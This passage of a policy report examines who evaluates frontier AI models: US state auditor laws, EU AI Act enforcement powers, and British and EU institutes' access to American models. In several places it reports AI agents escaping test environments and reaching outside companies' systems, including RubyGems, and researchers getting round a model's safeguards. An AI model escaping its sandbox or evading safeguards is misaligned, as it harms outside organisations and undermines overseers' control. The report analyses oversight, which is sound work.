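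To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the state a description of its services, any certifications it holds and the procedures it follows. Registration does not test the auditor's competence, and the state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register. State-licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's standards on independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

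The independence rules bar an auditor from assessing a system that it helped to build, or from assigning anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company can therefore apply as soon as the audit is over, which is a reason to be lenient.

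AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit, so California will have a register but no audit requirement for frontier developers. Illinois requires audits but has no register at present, and California's will open a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin, too late to help with them. MultiState points out that the Illinois timetable leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

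A second California law, SB 813, comes closer to a system of licensed evaluators. It sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, the state will require these organisations to have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. How strict these requirements are will matter more than their existence. Since the framework is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

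The table compares METR and Redwood's investigation with the terms of the two state laws on auditors.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What may it see? | What may it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of a model | Transcripts, messages and interviews with staff; not the main model | Its own report, after OpenAI's redactions |
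| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | All the material it reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| California register, by 2029 | Not specified, but the auditor must be registered | Not specified; reasonable pay is allowed | No new right of access; the auditor must report gaps in what it saw | The report goes to the audited company, with no duty to publish it |

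### Developers' promises to admit outsiders

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn much more than a laboratory that receives a finished model for a few days. They could see how a developer trains and uses models that it never releases, and they would already be there when something went wrong.

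METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI suggest what this might look like. Access to staff and internal records let the investigators learn things that no outsider could have learned from the public product. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which proposes minimum conditions for this kind of work, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, and OpenAI had the right to redact. If a developer can also choose its embedded evaluators and end their stay, the evaluators have a reason to avoid conflict with it. A promise to admit them is therefore weak evidence of their independence unless it also settles who selects them, who pays them and what they can publish without permission.

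The White House Accord of 29 September, signed by President Trump and six technology companies, includes an external auditor alongside internal controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that objects to its auditor's conclusions does not face the legal consequences that breaching the Illinois act could bring. Auditors can also do very different jobs. An accounting firm could confirm that a company follows its own procedures, as in Illinois, without learning whether the company's newest model can plan a cyberattack.

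### Tests that reached real companies

Private evaluators can also cause harm. In 2026, during tests run with Irregular, a private security firm, models reached the systems of real companies that had not agreed to take part. The British institute, a state body, has also had a testing accident. But private tests add a difficulty because when one company supplies the model and another helps to run the test, each may assume that the other has checked the limits on what the model can reach.

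These incidents strengthen the case for public rules. A government that licensed evaluators could require them to isolate their tests, monitor them constantly and report any escape, and could withdraw the licence of any firm that did not comply. The new state laws do not impose these requirements. California's register covers only compliance auditors. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the term mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. If a model under test broke into a company's systems and did little damage, the developer would probably not have to report it, and the Illinois act does not require a report from the firm that helped to run the test.

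### Whether state evaluators are any more neutral

A public institute has to please its government, even if supporters of state testing are right that it has no client to please. The Trump administration redirected the American centre after taking office in 2025 and reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments in 2026, without having to show that any of the centre's tests were wrong.

METR published its findings about OpenAI in August 2026, about two months after the reported halt. Americans could then learn more about what leading models were doing from a non-profit than from the government's own evaluator. This is probably the best evidence for keeping some testing outside the state, although a single case cannot show that private evaluators will always be freer to speak. METR also needed permission, from OpenAI, just as the American centre needed it from the administration.

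Wählisch argues that deciding which risks are acceptable is a political choice, so Germany neither can nor should remove politics from a publicly funded institute. But he thinks scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. He recommends that the institute have stable funding, freedom to publish and openly stated research priorities.

The American case suggests that stable funding would not be enough. The centre kept its budget, but the administration changed its purpose and its leaders. A legal right to publish would have helped more, because the administration could have stopped the assessments only by changing the law or openly breaking it. Rules on when a government may dismiss the director would also help. None of these measures protects findings that the government can lawfully classify, and the tests the state is best suited to run often involve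 secrets.

Licensing would not free private evaluators from politics either. A government that issues licences can refuse one to a critic or revoke it after an unwelcome report. California's law limits this risk by requiring the state to give an auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision before striking it off. If a German or Japanese government relied on American organisations such as METR and Redwood, the evaluations would be less exposed to pressure from its own ministers, but it could not tell the evaluators what to test, and American law would govern what they could share.

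Developers may not fully report the results of either public or private evaluations. Wählisch observes that companies can mention government tests in their reports on a model without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the remedies adequate. The Illinois act would allow much the same with private testers, because it requires a developer to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement but not to publish their conclusions.

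## The case for evaluation backed by legal power: the European Union

OpenAI had to agree to the terms before METR could investigate its agents, and the British institute cannot make a developer fix the problems its tests find. People who want evaluation backed by legal power think evaluation changes little under these conditions. A developer can hand over its model late, or not at all, and it decides what to do about the results. They propose an evaluator that can demand the model and an authority that can order the developer to act.

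Voluntary tests can prompt companies to fix problems. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that the British institute found in GPT-5, although no British law required it to. But repairing a safeguard costs much less than delaying a model for months or withdrawing it from sale, and legal power matters most when acting on a finding would be expensive.

The EU has gone furthest in backing evaluation with legal power. A 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, described the AI Office as the only body of its kind with regulatory powers. Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

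### What the AI Act requires of developers

According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The act calls such a company the provider, which for a frontier model is normally the developer.

Article 51 defines models that pose "systemic risk" as those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Operations are easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing, so a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model. The Commission can therefore add models on other grounds, such as the results of capability evaluations, the number of users or the tools a model can use.

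Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models of all sizes to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

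Under the act, the developer is therefore still the first to test its model, but it must do so, and a public authority can check its work. Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice that spells out their duties. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and find another way to show that it does.

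### From a request for documents to a recall

Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer. The developer's staff can also report violations to the office through a secure online tool. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can alert the office to a systemic risk.

The office can then use Article 91 to request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

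Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The office may check whether the developer is complying if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. So the office has to ask for information before it tests a model for compliance, but apparently not before it tests for systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

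The Commission can demand access to the model for either purpose. This access can be through an API, the interface other software uses to send questions to a model, or by other technical means, including source code, according to the paragraphs reproduced in Bluenote Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*. An implementing regulation with the practical details took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that the draft also covered access to a model's weights. Evaluators who have the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so they do not have to rely on the developer to supply the right version.

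Another clause in the draft would allow the Commission to order developers to switch off any logging that could track its tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this clause in April because a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. The British institute faced a similar problem in its trial with Anthropic and used a secure enclave to keep its questions hidden, whereas the Commission would rely on a legal order.

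If an evaluation finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to meet its obligations, and to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

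Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, and for obstructing an evaluation.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days' sales, and a rich developer might pay that to avoid giving evaluators access to a model. Losing the European market would hurt it much more, so the power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

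### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Both dates may be right if the requests went out over several days.

In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, what independent outside evaluations they allow, and how they monitor their models after release. It did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the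 office.

Mondaq describes requests for information to model developers as legally binding, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores one. According to Mätzler, however, the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that the companies were free not to answer. The act allows simple requests of that kind to companies that offer certain AI products.

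OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before these became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to hacks of outside organisations by the two companies' agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests on safety and security, so she may have meant those requests rather than a new round.

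Legal power made a practical difference at this point, because a body without it could only have asked again. But the answer to a request is still the developer's own account. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who calls such requests "a necessary first step" that cannot enforce the act alone. By mid-October the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

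Developers may fail to report incidents even when the law requires it. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The reporting duty already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. In October, members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that many other incidents may go unreported.

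### Whether the powers reach a model before release

Capability evaluations are most useful before release, while the developer can still change its plans. But the AI Act regulates products and exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, make the same complaint in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

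The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An official who spoke to Euronews anonymously said the Commission would not enforce the act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

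If the official is right, the AI Office cannot enforce the act against a dangerous model that stays inside its test environment until the developer releases it in Europe. The act would then give the office a right of access to models on the market and some power over models that have already caused trouble, but no clear right to pre-deployment access, which the British and American institutes obtain by agreement. On Scannell's reading, the act would not apply even if a model escaped its test environment.

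Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares about a practical weakness. When the office objects to a model, the developer can reply that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident and specify the measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problems.

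### How ENISA obtained Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September 2026, Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

The agency seems to have obtained both by agreement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) quotes Regnier, who credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and cited no article of the act. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) presents the tests as an early use of Article 55, but that article only lists developers' duties. Article 92 gives a right of access to the Commission and its AI Office, but not to ENISA, which is a separate agency.

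The negotiations with Anthropic took months. The company previewed Mythos in April, and 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in May to demand access for ENISA. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then argued over its type and scope, and American restrictions on foreign access caused further delay. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners had, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. It got OpenAI's Astra much faster, about a week after the model's launch on 3 September.

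Neither case was pre-deployment access, since both models had already gone to some customers. The AI Office's new powers may still have helped it get access. Anthropic made its offer before 2 August but granted access only in September, by which time the Commission could threaten a formal demand. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the access, and the easing of the American restrictions could explain the timing equally well.

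The Commission also wants to test the most advanced models itself. In September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Staff and political will

Counts of the AI Office's staff vary. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The New Indian Express later gave a total of about 125. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit that enforces the rules. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more would join, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

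None of these figures shows how many people can test a frontier model, and none includes outside evaluators under contract. Even if everyone in the safety team could test one, the office would have fewer than half the British institute's 90 specialists. The office can get scientific advice from the Scientific Panel and from its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose job includes supporting model testing and evaluation.

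Benifei considers the staff far too small for the risks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that because staff are short, the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She also expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape what follows for years.

The act allows the Commission to order a developer to act but does not require it to, so the Commission must also be willing to use its powers. An EU official admitted anonymously to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might think twice before using them fully against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A serious finding about an American model could have no more effect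 in Brussels than in London if the Commission decided that the consequences of acting on it would be too severe.

### Whether the evaluator should also be the regulator

Germany has chosen to keep AISI Deutschland out of regulation. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups there want testing clearly separated from regulation because they expect developers to cooperate more openly with testers who do not regulate them. Much of what an evaluator wants to see, such as an unreleased model or a safety team's private doubts, could also be used as evidence against the developer. If the evaluator could impose fines, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to hand over only what the law requires. In 2024, CFG raised the same concern about the AI Office.

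The evidence for this argument is mixed. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, so an evaluator's skill may matter as much as its lack of power. Evaluators without legal powers also don't always get the access they want. According to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, the British institute did not receive the newest Mythos either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents just before it gained the power to fine them, perhaps partly because of that power.

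The main advantage of combining evaluation and enforcement is that the evaluator can act on what it finds. If the AI Office's testers discovered that a model on the European market could help someone make a pathogen, the office could demand the developer's records and start the process of restricting the model. A separate institute would have to persuade the developer or inform a regulator, and a promise of confidentiality might prevent it from passing on the details. The regulator might then have to repeat the test before it could defend an order in court. Combining the roles also means the state doesn't have to hire scarce specialists for two bodies.

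But a regulator is less free to explore. The Commission has to give a legal basis, a purpose and reasons whenever it demands access, whereas researchers at an institute can examine a new model because they do not know what it can do. Nobody may have thought to name some of the worst dangers in a legal request. A regulator's testers may also feel political pressure, because if the Commission wants to avoid a dispute with Washington, it will not welcome an alarming result from its own staff. An independent institute could publish the same result, and the Commission would then have to explain why it had not acted.

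CFG concluded in 2024 that the AI Office might do better to focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution. One reason was that the office still had no head of its AI safety unit and no chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. That criticism is weaker now that the office has a safety team of 38 and a lead scientific adviser.

As a middle course, the act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run a test and then act on the result itself. INESIA's support for French regulators divides the work in a similar way. Using outside experts would give the Commission skills that it does not have in-house, but it would not win the trust that the German groups hope for, because developers would still know that the findings were going to a regulator.

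Germany can separate evaluation from enforcement more easily than most countries, because the AI Office holds the powers that the German institute lacks. If AISI Deutschland found a serious danger in a model on the European market, the Commission could still demand access to the model and order changes, provided someone alerted it. The German government could publish a rule in advance that the institute would keep ordinary findings confidential but report any severe danger that a developer refused to address. Developers would then know what they risked by cooperating. Japan has no authority with comparable powers over model developers, so its institute will have to rely on persuasion.

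## Who gets access to the models

Most countries that want to test frontier models have no company that builds one. Britain is one of them, so its institute works mainly on models from American developers. In 2026 it tested several of them before release, which shows that a state can evaluate models built abroad. But the American government intervened twice that year over who could use such models, and the second time it asked developers to make British testers wait.

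### Mythos in April

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers did.

The British institute was among the first to test Mythos. A week after the announcement, the UK government told business leaders in an open letter that the institute had found the model substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any it had previously assessed. Germany at first had no access, and Japan negotiated for it partly through the US Treasury. Governments without the model had to rely on what Anthropic and the British published.

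Anthropic later gave more organisations access, and by early June Glasswing had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. This let more organisations use the model for defence, but a bank that uses Mythos to check its own software is not evaluating the model for its government.

### The export controls of June

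On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to Glasswing partners. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

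On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published later that month, reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing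 down the problem, though it also said that researchers at the American testing centre had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis was unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. He cited two provisions:

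- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these provisions reached that far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have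 that power. And although the second provision concerns particular countries, Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The dispute over remote access affects foreign evaluators who send questions to a model on the developer's computers and never receive its weights. They would not need an American licence under the older interpretation, but would under Lutnick's letter. The British institute's office in San Francisco would not have exempted it, because the letter also covered foreign nationals in the United States.

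The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to the model for a group of American organisations. On 30 June he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still working out with the government how to give more American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

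National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. The government could also restrict access without export controls. In the same weeks, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

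When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to supply the safeguards for testing, lend technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and provide computing power. It made no similar promise to other governments in that announcement. The American government already had testing agreements with at least five developers, so foreign institutes were now asking for models from companies with growing obligations at home.

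### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to some American organisations. It was coordinating with the American government on wider access, according to tbreak, a technology site that examined what customers in the United Arab Emirates could use. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time.

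In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". But he added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began on 3 September. Since the institute had one American company's newest model in the same week that it lacked another's, the White House was probably not yet keeping every new American model from British testers.

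On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) describes a request to several American laboratories, including these two, so other laboratories may have received it as well.

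A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy is hard to reconcile with the British institute's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American agencies finished their own tests first each time.

The American reason for limiting access is serious. A model that is very good at finding flaws will find them in American government networks too, and it could leak from any additional organisation that holds it. But British hospitals and banks face the same danger, and without access their government would lose time to prepare. Americans also benefit when British testers find a weakness in a safeguard and the developer repairs it for everyone.

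The delay the White House asked for could have much the same effect as a permanent refusal. The executive order of 2 June allows the American government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The British institute's most thorough tests take several weeks. If a developer released its model as soon as the American review ended, the institute could begin testing only when customers already had the model. It would still learn what the model could do, but too late to have faults fixed before release.

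### Whether Britain had lost access

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had not released Argon to the public because of safety concerns, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

News organisations disagreed about what had happened in the meantime. Some reported that Britain had lost access and then regained it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, drawing on the Telegraph, said the White House had reversed a ban after Narayan lobbied against it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, also described a reversal. A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*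 that access had returned after 17 days.

In the other account, Britain never lost access in general. Narayan said he had worked with the American government to "retain" access. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss, and de Zoete had written in September that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it, and the White House did ask developers to hold models back. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic withheld any other model from the institute because of that request. British ministers had a reason to play down the problem, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was presenting the institute as a leader in AI safety at the United Nations that week.

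The 17 days are the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, so they should not be taken as the length of a ban. The White House must have made its request before the first report, and by 12 October Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks.

Narayan's example is also weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that received the request, and Argon is a Google model. He did not list the other models under test. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation.

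Better evidence came on 1 December, when the institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute ran both models with their safeguards switched off, so OpenAI was still giving British testers versions that ordinary customers could not buy. This does not establish that the testers had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and it is not evidence about access to Anthropic's models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

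### Five routes to a foreign model

Governments can get access to foreign models by agreement with the developer, by purchase, through diplomacy, by legal demand, or by downloading models with open weights. The table compares what each route can provide.

| Route | Which version can the evaluator get? | When? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Often one with safeguards reduced or removed | Before release, if the developer agrees | The developer or its government |
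| Purchase | The version sold to customers, with safeguards | After release | The developer or its government |
| Diplomacy | Whatever the governments and the developer settle on | Before or after release | The developer or its government |
| Legal demand | Whatever the law entitles the evaluator to, possibly including weights | Mostly after the model enters the market | The developer, by staying out of the market; possibly its government, through export controls |
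| Open weights | The whole model, with safeguards that the evaluator can remove | As soon as the developer publishes it | Nobody once it is public, but the developer may not publish the next one |

Voluntary agreements have given Britain the best access to models of any country outside the United States, and the AI Security Institute does not want to put them at risk. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which the institute published on the day of Narayan's speech, stresses that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

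Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that Britain can no longer assume it will have this access. They recommend that the institute also do work that depends less on early access, such as helping British testing companies become trusted suppliers and researching how to verify and trace what AI agents do. This work would keep the institute useful even if developers stopped sending it models. But it would not show the government what the newest models could do, so it would only partly make up for losing access.

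**Purchase.** Any government can buy access to a model as a customer. This works for evaluating safeguards but can give misleading results about capabilities. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic also set the filters to block many harmless requests about cybersecurity. An evaluator who bought access to Fable and gave it a hacking exercise might therefore measure the filters or Opus 4.8 instead of Fable's abilities.

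Buying access also makes it harder to keep the test secret. Customers must let Anthropic keep their data from Fable for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. A government that sent Fable questions based on classified knowledge of biological weapons would leave those questions on a foreign company's computers.

Some models are also not for sale. In September a customer in the United Arab Emirates could pay for access to Fable 5.1 but not to Mythos 5.1. In June paying customers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 within hours of a letter from the US government.

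Diplomacy is the obvious route to access when the obstacle is another government. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few countries can offer such a summit, and Britain also had an institute whose work American companies already valued. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for access to Mythos 5.

A government that obtains models as a favour may also find it harder to regulate the companies that make them. Some British politicians want stricter rules for American developers, NDTV Profit reports, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Ministers considering a law that Trump disliked would now have to ask whether their institute might be denied the next model, though there is no evidence that Britain promised anything in return for its access in October.

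**Legal demand.** A right to demand access, such as the AI Office has, gives a government bargaining power over a developer that wants to sell in its market, but less over one that does not. Anthropic initially kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, and a foreign regulator would have struggled to argue that a model nobody in its country could use was on its market. If the American government also required an export licence, the developer might have to choose between breaking American law and paying a foreign fine. It would probably obey its own government and, if necessary, leave the foreign market.

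A country could also try to build frontier models itself. Narayan argues that Britain needs to develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI, and the government is investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in an AI hardware plan. A British frontier developer would give the institute a model that the US government could not so easily withhold. The institute would still need access to American models, because British hospitals would face attacks that use those too.

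### What open-weight models can show

An evaluator can test an open-weight model in secret and as often as it likes, but the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of how far open models lagged behind closed ones at cyber tasks. Two recent open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up.

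By testing open models, a government can learn what criminals can already do with them. If GLM-5.2 can break into a type of network that many town councils use, the government has to help those councils now, whatever unreleased models Anthropic or OpenAI may have. A new institute can also use the tests to practise with its tools and to look for back doors or political bias in models that local companies may adopt.

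However, a government that tests only open models gets no advance warning of new capabilities, which is the main benefit of early access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. If the institute's range applies to it, the model was about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released between mid-November 2025 and mid-February 2026, before Mythos. A German team that downloaded GLM-5.2 on its release day would still not have learned what Mythos had been able to do since April.

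If the gap stayed the same, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. The British government, which had test results in April, would therefore have roughly four to seven months to strengthen its defences before such abilities became freely available. A government that could test only open models would not learn of the danger until the model was released to everyone.

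In its April letter, the UK government reported the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. If the estimate refers to the length of tasks models can complete, as METR's time horizon does, the best closed models could manage tasks twice as long as an open model four months behind, and about 3.4 times as long as one seven months behind. These figures are rough because progress is uneven and an attack may depend more on one difficult step than on the total length of the work.

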